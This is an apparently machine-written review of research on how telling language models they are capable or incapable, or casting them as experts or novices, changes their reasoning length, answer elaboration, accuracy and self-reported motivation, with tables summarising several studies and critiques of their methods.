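# Telling a language model it is capable or incapable: effects on effort, elaboration and self-assessment

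## What a capability frame is, and how a model's effort is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short string of characters that is often a common word and sometimes only part of a rarer one. The text a person gives the model to respond to is the prompt. Many products put a system prompt before it, in which the company that runs the product specifies how the model should behave, such as what role to take or how long its replies should be. The model processes both as a single sequence of tokens, and anything in that sequence can affect what it writes next.

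Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and can run to tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Models with freely downloadable parameters show the full trace, but commercial models often don't. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that the company charges for reasoning tokens although its API does not display them, and according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users get only a summary. Researchers outside the company can therefore learn how long such a model reasoned, but much less about what it wrote.

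A capability frame is wording, or training data, that presents the model as good or bad at a task. "You are excellent at geometry", placed before a geometry problem, is a high frame, and "You usually get geometry wrong" is a low one. The frame leaves the problem unchanged but may change the model's effort (how much work it does on the task), its elaboration (how much detail and explanation the visible answer contains), its accuracy, and whether it answers at all. People routinely put high frames into prompts, so it is useful to know whether they have any effect. Frames also matter for interpreting self-reports, which are a model's statements about its own competence. If one sentence in a prompt can shift both the report and the performance, the report is harder to treat as a measurement.

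### How a frame reaches a model

There are three routes.

- A statement or a role in the prompt. "You are a leading organic chemist, and problems like this one are easy for you." The first half of that sentence sets up a persona, a character that the model is to speak as. A persona can imply ability without ever mentioning it.
- Training data. Developers can train a model further on texts whose speaker reacts to tasks as a capable or an incapable person would: "I've never been able to do long division, so I'll just put down a guess."
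- The model's own forecast. The model first estimates its chances, and the estimate then becomes part of the text from which it continues: "I would put my chance of solving this at about 20 percent."

Prompt frames are the easiest to test, because an experimenter can change one sentence and leave the rest alone. Training changes the model's parameters, so its effect can outlast any particular wording, but the training texts also teach a tone and a typical length, which makes the frame's own effect harder to isolate. Forecasts are hard to test because they may be right. A hard task can lead to both a low forecast and poor work, even if the forecast has no effect on the work.

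### Self-efficacy, and why it may not carry over

The expectation that belief in ability raises effort comes from research on people. *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) defines the term as a person's conviction that they can carry out the behaviour a result requires. It distinguishes this from the belief that the behaviour would produce the result. For example, someone can be sure that daily practice makes a pianist and still doubt that they could keep it up. In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy affects whether people attempt something, how much effort they put in and how long they persist against obstacles, provided they have the skills and some incentive. It has four sources: a person's own successes and failures, seeing others succeed, what others tell them, and their bodily state, such as signs of anxiety. Bandura considered what others say a weak source, because people may not believe it,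 especially when it contradicts their experience, and later failures easily undo any confidence it produced.

A high frame in a prompt is only telling. So even a model that resembled people closely might respond to it rather little.

The evidence on people is also more mixed than the theory suggests. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that tracked the same people over time. They found a corrected correlation of .23 between self-efficacy and performance, which fell to a nonsignificant .06 once they controlled for the linear trend. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, argue that confidence can sensibly reduce effort, because someone who is sure of one task can save time for the next. In their study of people taking a mathematics test, confidence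 reduced effort most clearly when time was short.

They also describe an experiment by Vancouver and colleagues from 2008 that is worth keeping in mind. Participants had to click on squares moving around a screen, and chose beforehand how many seconds to give each one, from none to ten. The smaller the square, the more often they skipped it. But when they did make an attempt, they gave small squares more time than large ones. Low confidence went with more giving up and, among those who tried, with more effort. (The size of the square also changed how hard the task really was, so confidence was not the only thing that varied.)

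Applying the term self-efficacy to models raises additional doubts. A model at the start of a conversation normally has no memory of earlier attempts to compare with the prompt's claims. It can also respond to a frame by imitating similar texts from its training. An admission of incompetence might lead to a short, apologetic answer because such answers tend to follow such admissions. A warning about frequent mistakes might work as an instruction to check. Neither response would require anything like a belief, and the first would reduce effort while the second would increase it. It is safest to use the term only for a model's answers to questions about its own ability, such as a rating of how sure it is that it can do a task.

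### What researchers can count

Nobody observes effort directly in models or people. The most common proxy in models is the number of reasoning tokens, which is easy to collect and which companies report even when they hide the reasoning trace. Companies also offer developers an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude models skip thinking on simple tasks at the lowest level and have no constraint on thinking depth at the highest.

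A count of reasoning tokens leaves out much of a model's effort. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, written for programmers who let the model work on their files, says that effort also covers how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues through a multi-step task before checking in with the user.

The number of tokens in the visible answer measures elaboration. It is a poor measure of effort when a model has a separate trace, because the model can write a long trace before a one-line answer, or pad its answer. Older models without a separate trace put their working and explanation in the same text, so a token count can't separate the two. The motivation study in the next section relies on such a count.

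Judged effort is a score that a human rater or another model gives after reading the output. A judge can notice things that a count misses, such as a skipped case or a proper check of the result. But a long, confident answer probably looks like hard work, so the score may partly measure length and tone again.

Persistence is the number of attempts a model makes, or steps it takes, before it stops. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by choosing "I don't know". Researchers need to record abstention separately because it can distort averages. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model spends 500 tokens on each easy question and 2,000 on each hard one. The average is 1,250. If a low frame makes the model decline all the hard questions, the average over the questions it attempts drops to 500, even though it still spends the same number of tokens on each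 easy question.

Accuracy is the outcome most users care about, but it doesn't measure effort. Extra work doesn't change accuracy on questions the model already gets right or cannot get right. A frame may also raise accuracy by making answers longer, which is part of the problem of separating changes in belief from changes in style.

### The log length ratio

To compare lengths under two frames, a convenient figure is the log length ratio,

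ln(L_high / L_low),

where L_high is the number of tokens under the high frame, L_low the number under the low frame, and ln the natural logarithm. If a model writes 1,200 tokens under the high frame and 900 under the low one, the ratio is 1.33 and its logarithm 0.29. To get back to a percentage, raise e to that power and subtract one, which gives 33% more. A value of zero means no difference. Swapping the frames only changes the sign, whereas with percentages the same gap is 33% more in one direction and 25% less in the other.

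Logarithms also keep a few very long traces from dominating the result. Suppose the high frame doubles the trace from 100 tokens to 200 on one task and leaves it at 10,000 on another. Adding up the tokens before dividing gives an increase of about 1%, while averaging the two log ratios gives 0.35, or an increase of 41%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the change in total tokens and the second the change on a typical task, so a study should make clear which one it reports.

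Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, uses the same conversion from logarithms to percentages. Models split text into tokens differently, so raw counts can't be compared between models, but ratios calculated within each model can. Davidson also dropped 19 of about 27,000 cases because their traces had zero tokens, and zero has no logarithm. Dropping so few is harmless, but it would matter a great deal in an experiment where one frame led the model to skip its reasoning altogether. The share of skipped traces would then need to be reported separately.

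### What moves the length of a trace

If length measured effort well, it should change with a developer's effort setting, increase on harder tasks, and not be affected by irrelevant material. Recent experiments support the expectation about harder tasks much better than the other two.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at the low, medium and high effort settings on six kinds of task: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, problems about relations between items, and intuitive judgements about causes. For each model and task, they divided the average trace length at high effort by the average at low effort. The ratio was about 1.0 for both kinds of arithmetic, so the setting had almost no effect on trace length. It had more effect on the logic and relational problems,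 where traces were longer to begin with, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks.

Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only caps how much the model may write, while training has already fixed how much it writes on a given problem. The data also allow another interpretation. Extra reasoning can add little on arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers, so even a setting that did control reasoning effort might have no visible effect there. The study covers a single family of models, and Hu and Wang call token counts a coarse proxy for computation.

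Their main question was whether the setting alters the match between trace length and the time people need for the same problems. The average match was nearly identical at all three levels, but the formal test was inconclusive. Its Bayes factors were 0.41 to 0.43, where 1 favours neither side and only values below one third count as moderate evidence of no difference. Hu and Wang found a clearer result for difficulty within arithmetic, where the harder version of a sum (three numbers instead of two, for instance) had the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons.

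For experiments on frames, this matters mostly when choosing tasks. If a high and a low frame produce equally long traces on simple sums, we learn very little about the frames' effect, because even the control built to change trace length barely changes it on those sums.

Davidson's study extends the link between length and difficulty to questions that have no correct answer. He showed each of 1,854 US adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the difficulty through the slurs in the posts. The choice was easy when one post contained a much worse slur than the other, and harder when both contained the same slur or neither had one, because the judge then had to weigh other things, such as the topic or the replies.

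People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur than over other pairs, and the models' traces were between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Averaged over each combination of slurs, the models' trace lengths correlated with human response times at 0.85 to 0.93, but for single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. Much of that weakness comes from the human response times, since how long one person takes over one pair depends on more than its difficulty. The weak correlation is still a reason to trust averages over many tasks and to read little into any single trace.

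Davidson also had three raters code 200 of Gemini's trace summaries for the factors they mentioned. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases when the slurs were identical and 78% when they differed. They also mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs were identical. Judging from these summaries, the extra length seems to have contained extra considerations. The task has no right answers, so it is impossible to say whether the extra length produced better decisions.

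If difficulty alone can quadruple the length of a trace, a slightly uneven mix of tasks would hide the effect of a frame that changes the length by a third. Comparing frames therefore requires running each task under both frames and comparing the results task by task.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) show in *Reasoning Shift* that trace length can also change a great deal when the task stays the same and nobody has mentioned ability. They gave five reasoning models 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. The models saw each problem alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation, and together with a second independent problem. The next table gives the results for the mathematics problems after Shakespeare. Its log length ratios compare the average trace length in that condition with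 the average for the problem alone.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare | Log length ratio | Accuracy, alone and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −0.56 | 74.5%, 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −0.39 | 72.7%, 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −0.71 | 73.8%, 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −0.15 | 82.8%, 80.3% |
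| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −0.24 | 74.8%, 70.8% |

The largest drop in reasoning length in the main experiment was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on the science questions after an unrelated exchange. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing reasoning was apparently unnecessary. But when gpt-oss-120b's traces on the mathematics problems shortened by half, its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. The only exception to the shortening was Kimi K2 on the mathematics problems, where its traces were about 3% longer after an unrelated exchange.

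The models mainly cut checking. Rodionov and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3-32B on an easier set of mathematics problems and found that placing Shakespeare before the problem shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. They then took almost finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in front and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens, which also made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" rarer. Given identical partial traces from problems it had first solved in isolation, the model chose the highest confidence level 62% of the time without the irrelevant text and 90% of the time with it. A researcher who saw only the shorter traces and higher confidence could easily conclude that something had convinced the model of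 its own ability.

Restoring the length of the reasoning did not fully restore the accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, on examples with irrelevant text mixed in. After this training, its reasoning traces were almost as long when 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation preceded the problem as when none did (2,606 tokens against 2,869), but it solved 89.8% of the problems instead of 96.1%.

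A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%. A capability frame written as an elaborate persona can easily be that long, so an experiment that compares it with no persona can't separate the effect of what the persona says from the effect of its length. A neutral passage of the same length makes a fairer comparison.

Rodionov and colleagues tested a prompt that demanded the absolute maximum effort, with every step written out and every assumption checked. On the mathematics problems alone, it lengthened the reasoning traces of Gemma 4 31B by 15% and those of gpt-oss-120b by 14%, and left Qwen3.5-27B's unchanged. Accuracy rose by about one point at most. A sentence that merely calls the model capable contains no such demand, so it would be somewhat surprising if it changed the length of these models' reasoning much more than this prompt did.

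## Telling a model directly that it can or cannot do a task

The most direct evidence on telling a model it can or cannot do a task comes from two studies of older models that don't write a separate reasoning trace. In both, adding a sentence to the task prompt changed the models' answers. But many of the added sentences also contained advice, a challenge or an emotional appeal, so it is hard to tell whether the claim about ability had any effect by itself.

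### A prefix that calls the task too difficult

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave 1,305 short tasks to five 2024-generation models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. The tasks ranged from writing a program that solves a quadratic equation to counting from one to a billion. Some required physical actions, which a text model cannot perform, and others were requests that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds.

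Each task came either alone or after one of ten short prefixes. Eight were meant to motivate the model, through encouragement, purpose, legacy, competition, guilt, punishment, a $1,000 reward or the loss of money. The other two were meant to demotivate it. One of these, the futility prefix, is the study's closest match to a low frame. It says that the task is "likely too difficult for you", that effort will make no real difference, and that there is "no point in trying hard".

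The researchers measured each outcome in a separate session. In one, the model rated its motivation to do the task from 1 to 100. In another, it saw two tasks, one with the prefix, and was told to pick one and do it, but the researchers stopped it before it began the answer. In a third, it did the task, with at most 1,000 tokens for the answer. GPT-4o then graded every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, one of which was effort and engagement. The researchers averaged the seven grades to measure overall performance.

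The next table shows the effect of the futility prefix compared with no prefix. The changes are differences between the averages in the study's appendix. Negative values in the last column mean answers were shorter with the prefix.

| Model | Reported motivation (1–100) | How often it chose the discouraged task | Judged effort (1–7) | Overall performance (1–7) | Log length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
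| GPT-4o | +4.2 | 24.7% | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −3.0 | 13.9% | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −9.0 | 2.4% | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28.7 | 0.7% | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.4 | 21.0% | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.15 |

Answers became about 6% to 18% shorter. Every change in effort, performance and length was statistically significant, but with more than a thousand tasks even small changes are. A better measure of size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the task-by-task changes, which can be calculated from the reported t statistics. This ratio ranges from 0.08 (GPT-4o) to 0.26 (GPT-4o Mini) for judged effort, and from 0.17 to 0.51 for length. By the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so these effects are modest, even though the prefix openly advises the model not to try.

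The effect on choice was much larger. The models picked the task with the futility prefix only 12.5% of the time on average, whereas they would pick each task about half the time if neither had a prefix. This doesn't have to involve motivation, though, because it is sensible to choose the other task when told that one is probably too hard and not worth the trouble.

Reported motivation didn't track the other outcomes very well. GPT-4o rated itself more motivated with the futility prefix than without it, yet chose the discouraged task less than a quarter of the time and wrote slightly shorter answers. Mistral's rating hardly moved, while its answers shrank by 14%. Whatever shortened the answers, a drop in reported motivation was not a necessary step. (The appendix also prints identical ratings before and after the task for all ten prefixes with GPT-4o Mini. That looks like a copying error,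 and the entry for that model is less certain than the others.)

### Ability or advice?

The futility prefix combines a claim about ability, a claim that effort won't affect the result, and a recommendation not to try hard. In Bandura's terms, the first claim concerns self-efficacy and the second concerns the expected outcome. The recommendation is close to an instruction, and a model that followed it while ignoring both claims would also write less and do worse.

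The study's other demotivating prefix gives some reason to think that the parts of the futility prefix unrelated to ability helped shorten the answers. This other prefix presented the task as meaningless, and it shortened GPT-4o's answers by 40%, Gemini's by 39% and GPT-4o Mini's by 35%, more than twice the effect of the futility prefix on each model. Llama and Mistral shortened theirs by 15% and 9%, a little less than under the futility prefix. Measuring how much the ability claim and the advice each contribute would require an experiment that varied them separately.

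The measures also make it hard to tell whether the models' effort changed. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and was instructed to give the top effort grade to exceptionally detailed and thorough responses, so the effort grade partly measures elaboration. The effort grade is also hard to separate from the grades for quality and completeness, with which it correlated at 0.81 and 0.83. The token count doesn't show whether the models dropped useful steps or just wrote fewer pleasantries.

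The 1,000-token limit also makes the results harder to interpret. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens without any prefix, so a fair number must have been close to the limit or cut off by it. Cutting answers off would hide part of any difference in answer length and lower the grades of incomplete answers.

### Encouragement and threatened loss

Encouragement raised reported motivation in all five models, by 4 to 13 points, but did not consistently lengthen their answers. GPT-4o wrote 4% more and GPT-4o Mini 2% less, while Gemini and Mistral showed no reliable change. Llama's answers fell from 527 tokens to 435, almost exactly their length under the futility prefix (434), which tells the model it will probably fail.

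Encouragement and discouragement therefore had the same effect on the length of Llama's answers. The control condition had no prefix, so perhaps any added sentence would have shortened them. Comparing the two prefixes with each other mostly avoids this problem. In the other four models, encouraged answers were 10% to 18% longer than discouraged ones, so the content of the prefix did matter for them. However, the discouraging prefix also advised the model not to try, which may explain some of the difference.

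Changes in judged effort also differed between models. With encouragement, judged effort rose by 0.14 points for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Gemini, fell by 0.05 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.11 for Llama, and stayed about the same for Mistral. Overall performance fell slightly in three models and did not reliably change in the other two.

The prefix that threatened a loss of money did more to lengthen answers. GPT-4o's grew by 17%, Gemini's by 11%, GPT-4o Mini's by 7% and Mistral's by 4%. Nahum and colleagues describe this increase as consistent in the main text, but their appendix shows that Llama's answers became 8% shorter. Overall performance fell by 0.13 points for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.63 for Llama, and did not change reliably for the other two. Some of the longer answers may have run into the token limit, but this is still a clear case of elaboration increasing without any visible gain in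 quality.

Of the forty combinations of model and motivating prefix in the appendix, only one reliably improved overall performance. Telling Gemini about a competition added 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. The prefixes changed the models' ratings of their own motivation far more readily than they improved their performance.

### What the motivation ratings track

The study also compared tasks and found that those a model rated as more motivating tended to get better and longer answers. Averaged over the five models, the correlation between reported motivation and overall performance was 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked. The correlation with length was 0.18 to 0.30. Squaring these correlations shows that reported motivation shared 11% to 17% of its variation with performance and 3% to 9% with length.

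The highest correlations with performance come from ratings the model gave after the task, when it could see its answer and partly grade it. The ratings from before the task are more interesting because the model could base them only on the task itself. Those correlate with performance at 0.33.

The mix of tasks could explain this correlation, so it doesn't show that motivation produces effort. When a model refuses a request or explains that it can't do something physical, such as watering the plants, its response is short and gets poor grades for completion. The models also rated such tasks low, and the words most typical of their explanations for the lowest ratings included "capable", "physical", "illegal" and "unethical". If a model can predict which requests it will have to turn down, that would produce much of the observed correlation, whether or not anything like motivation affected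 its effort on the other tasks.

The ratings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second ratings of the same task. They also correlated at 0.47 with people's judgements of how motivated a typical human would be. Those judgements came from a survey of 162 people about 60 of the tasks, in which the other participants judged a typical AI system instead. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them can do. This seems to reflect how people talk about volunteering more than it predicts the models' own behaviour.

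In one session, the models also rated how confident they were that they could complete each task, which is effectively a self-efficacy question. This rating correlated at 0.78 with overall motivation, compared with 0.93 for a rating of interest. Nahum and colleagues collected the confidence ratings under every prefix but don't report how the prefixes changed them. We therefore don't know whether the futility prefix lowered the models' stated confidence, and we would want to know that before attributing shorter answers to reduced confidence.

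### Praise and criticism in an earlier generation

In the second study, *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) did ask models about self-efficacy. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, all date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers built on EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues that adds positive emotional sentences to a prompt and reportedly improved performance.

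Chen and colleagues wrote encouraging, provocative and critical sentences for each of six themes, 18 in total. For the theme of answer accuracy, the encouraging sentence was "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", the provocative one was "Show me the right answer." and the critical one was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." None of these contains a direct claim that the model is good or bad at the task. The sentences about competence and self-belief come closer to telling the model that it can or cannot do the task, but the published averages combine all six themes.

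The models did 23 tasks. Fourteen were simple exercises, such as turning a noun into its plural, and nine came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that language models of the time did poorly on. On those nine, all three tones raised the average accuracy of all three models. If a model worked harder because it accepted a claim that it was capable, criticism should not also have raised accuracy.

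For GPT-3.5, much of the gain also comes from one task, in which seven people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with what. Its accuracy on that task was 20.4% with the plain prompt and averaged 33.4% with encouragement, 41.0% with provocation and 36.3% with criticism. The next table shows the averages with and without object tracking, calculated from the scores for each task. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

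| Model and tasks | Accuracy with plain prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all nine tasks | 56.6% | +3.4 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, without object tracking | 61.1% | +2.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA 2, all nine tasks | 23.6% | +2.7 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| LLaMA 2, without object tracking | 26.3% | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Vicuna, all nine tasks | 22.7% | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
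| Vicuna, without object tracking | 24.2% | +2.2 | +1.6 | +2.1 |

With object tracking excluded, encouragement still raises GPT-3.5's score by about 2.2 points, but criticism raises it by only 0.1 and provocation lowers it by 0.6. GPT-3.5 is the only model for which encouragement looks clearly better than criticism. Vicuna gained almost the same from both, and LLaMA 2 gained slightly more from criticism.

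Some of the gains may have come simply from the added sentences making the model more likely to name one of the options. On object tracking with seven options, guessing would be right about 14% of the time. LLaMA 2 scored 2.4% with the plain prompt, probably because it failed to give a usable answer to most of the questions. With the added sentences it scored between 11.6% and 14.5%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

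Chen and colleagues also report results for the best of the six sentences in each tone, chosen separately for each task. The gains then look much larger. GPT-3.5's average with encouragement rises from 60.0% to 64.6%, and its gain on object tracking reaches 30.8 points. But picking the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. If the six sentences had no effect, and their scores varied randomly around the same true value with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The plain prompt had no such advantage because there was only one version of it. Someone using the method also couldn't know in advance which sentence would work best for their task.

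They then used each model's accuracy with the plain prompt to divide the tasks into a comfort zone (above 85%), a stretch zone (60% to 85%) and a panic zone (below 60%). They conclude that the added sentences help most in the stretch zone, as a theory of human learning would suggest. For LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, the stretch zone contains only four tasks each. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since encouragement raised its score by 2.5 points in the stretch zone and 3.3 in the panic zone (about half of the panic-zone gain comes from object tracking). Small gains in the comfort zone are unsurprising with or without the theory, because a model that is already right 97% of the time can't improve much.

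The self-efficacy scores come only from GPT-3.5 and appear only in a figure. Chen and colleagues report that encouragement raised the scores steadily, criticism tended to lower them, and the effect of provocation depended on the sentence. Lower scores did not go with lower accuracy overall, since critical sentences left average accuracy on the harder tasks unchanged or slightly higher. Scores and accuracy agreed more for individual sentences. For example, one critical sentence produced some of the lowest self-efficacy scores and some of the worst accuracy. This suggests a link, but the comparison covers only 18 sentences and one model.

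The study's evidence on elaboration consists of examples. In one, encouragement led to a more detailed and accurate analysis. In others, GPT-3.5 responded to criticism by discussing the problem without committing to an answer. The study doesn't count these cases, so it doesn't show whether criticism made the model answer less often. It also doesn't measure the length of responses.

### Newer models

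A brief search of research papers found no experiment in which the only change was telling a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 that it is good or bad at a task. Three recent studies address different but closely related questions.

The largest study, *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of offering money. It gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and counting zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times per condition. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt stated that there was no pay, 68.5% with a neutral prompt and 68.6% when the prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer. Some of the p-values in the paper's tables are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and standard errors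 are small enough to rule out a large effect. For a task that a model gets right half the time, the offer of money could plausibly have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points or raised it by as much as five.

Belotti and colleagues take this to mean that a language model has no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation. Their data don't establish that, because they compared accuracy across the payment conditions but not the number of reasoning tokens. Reasoning models vary that number a great deal, as the experiments with irrelevant text showed. In the motivation study, a promised reward of $1,000 also changed the length of answers, making Gemini's 9% longer and GPT-4o's 10% shorter. Changes in opposite directions could easily leave average accuracy unchanged.

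The tasks also left limited room for extra effort to improve scores. Nearly every model added the numbers correctly every time, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3 never solved a Sudoku or counted the zeros correctly in any condition. This may be because the researchers allowed only 2,048 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and counted anything longer as wrong. A model that responded to the offer by thinking for longer could therefore have scored worse.

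The second study, *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026), measured something closer to effort and found a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, investigated nine real problems in a software project of about 3,000 lines. It was given either the default prompt, one that expressed trust in its capability, autonomy and judgement, or one that threatened to replace it if it failed. Over five runs per condition, the model took an average of 27.6 investigative steps, such as reading a file or tracing a piece of code, with the default prompt. It took 48.0 with the trusting prompt, or 74% more, and 30.8 with the threatening one, which was not a significant change. With the trusting prompt, it also found 25% more problems that the task description hadn't mentioned.

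The trusting prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, a four-level framework for thinking about tasks, and ideas from Daoist, Zen and Stoic philosophy. The threatening prompt included a request for similar thoroughness but no comparable method. The 48 steps over nine problems average 5.3 per problem, about as many as a model would take if it simply followed the five-step method.

WUJI also developed the trusting prompt and decided which problems counted as hidden. An earlier comparison in the same paper reports 33 issues in total for the trusting prompt, of which 51 are hidden, which is impossible. The five-run experiment doesn't have this inconsistency, and its difference in steps is large enough to take seriously as an effect of the whole prompt, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the sentences on capability.

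The third study, *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model. In one part of the study, the prompt praised either caution or competence. The model hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt praised caution, and gave shorter but riskier answers when it praised competence. At the high effort setting, praise for caution also improved accuracy modestly.

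The competence wording rewarded confident, brief answers, so a model that wrote less was doing what the prompt asked for, and its shorter answers don't show that the high frame made it less careful. Similarly, in a prompt that says "you are an expert who answers with confidence", the request for confidence may well matter more than the claim of expertise.

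## Casting the model as an expert or a novice

Prompts such as "You are an expert in geometry" and "You are a person with primary school education" give the model a persona with its own level of ability, rather than describing the model's ability. Advice to make a model act as an expert was circulating on Reddit by mid-2023 and is still common. Novice personas are rarer, but they are more relevant to effort, because a worse answer from one can have two explanations.

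A model cast as a novice may answer worse because it does less work, as a discouraged person might, or because it is playing the part well. If someone asks a model to explain rusting as a seven-year-old would, a confused answer fits the request better than a correct account of electron transfer. Telling the model directly that it is incapable, as in "You usually get geometry wrong", is less ambiguous because it predicts a mistake without asking for one.

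The experiments below measured accuracy, judged quality or behaviour in games. None reports how many tokens the models used for reasoning, so the evidence on effort is indirect.

### Experts and small children in 2023

In an early experiment, reported in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects and four options per question. The prompt asked which option the model would choose if it were an expert in that subject, in another subject from the same field, or in a different field. On average, the models scored highest when cast as experts in the exact subject and lowest when cast as experts from a different field, as one would expect if they played their roles well.

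This doesn't show that expertise helped. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that the experiment had no condition without a persona. The closest substitute was a set of neutral roles such as "student" and "person". ChatGPT did about as well in those roles as it did as an expert from the right field, so it did worse as an expert from the wrong field than in a neutral role. Perhaps the wrong-field roles lowered accuracy more than the right-field roles raised it.

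The exact-subject persona also names the subject ("high school computer science expert"), which could help the model interpret the question. Salewski and colleagues repeated the test with the standard MMLU prompt, which names the subject in every condition. Accuracy rose overall, but the expert personas ranked in the same order, so the subject name can't explain the whole difference.

The same study cast the models as people aged 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20. In one task, Vicuna chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The prompt included its earlier choices and winnings, and it answered only "1" or "2". Average winnings rose with the persona's age up to 20 but not from 20 to 60. Llama 2 70B showed the same increase up to 20.

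To see how the choices changed, the researchers fitted a standard model from psychology,

P(choose machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂RU),

where V is the difference between the machines' estimated payouts, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A large β₁ means that the player goes for the machine that looks better, and a large β₂ means that the player tries the less familiar one. Older personas had a higher β₁ and a lower β₂. Real children also explore more than adults do. A player who simply chose more carelessly would normally have weaker preferences of both kinds, so the younger personas seem to have followed a somewhat different strategy.

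In another task, the models described types of bird and car in up to 45 words, and an image-recognition model tried to match photographs to the descriptions. For 196 types of car, accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when it played a twenty-year-old. The two-year-old's Hummer was "a big car that goes vroom vroom", which suits the persona but could describe many other cars. The youngest personas wrote short, simple descriptions, while the oldest used much more of the 45 words. Salewski and colleagues did not measure length, but they did measure reading level, which rose from about third grade to tenth for the cars.

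More detailed answers weren't always more accurate. When Vicuna played a twenty-year-old, it wrote a long description of the Hummer but named the wrong manufacturer, though it named the right one when playing a thirteen-year-old.

Later work made expert personas look less useful. According to the summary in Hu, Rostami and Thomason's *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles in 2024 and found no reliable benefit. The title of the 2024 study includes the claim that personas in system prompts "do not improve performances".

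### Does a matching expert help?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned the mixed findings into three requirements for a well-behaved model. It should do at least as well with an expert persona in the right field as with no persona. Irrelevant details of the persona, such as a name, should not affect its performance. Relevant attributes should have the expected effect, so the model should do better when the persona has more education or closer expertise.

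The researchers tested nine open models, three sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and professional subjects. The researchers extracted the answer from each written response and scored only whether it was correct.

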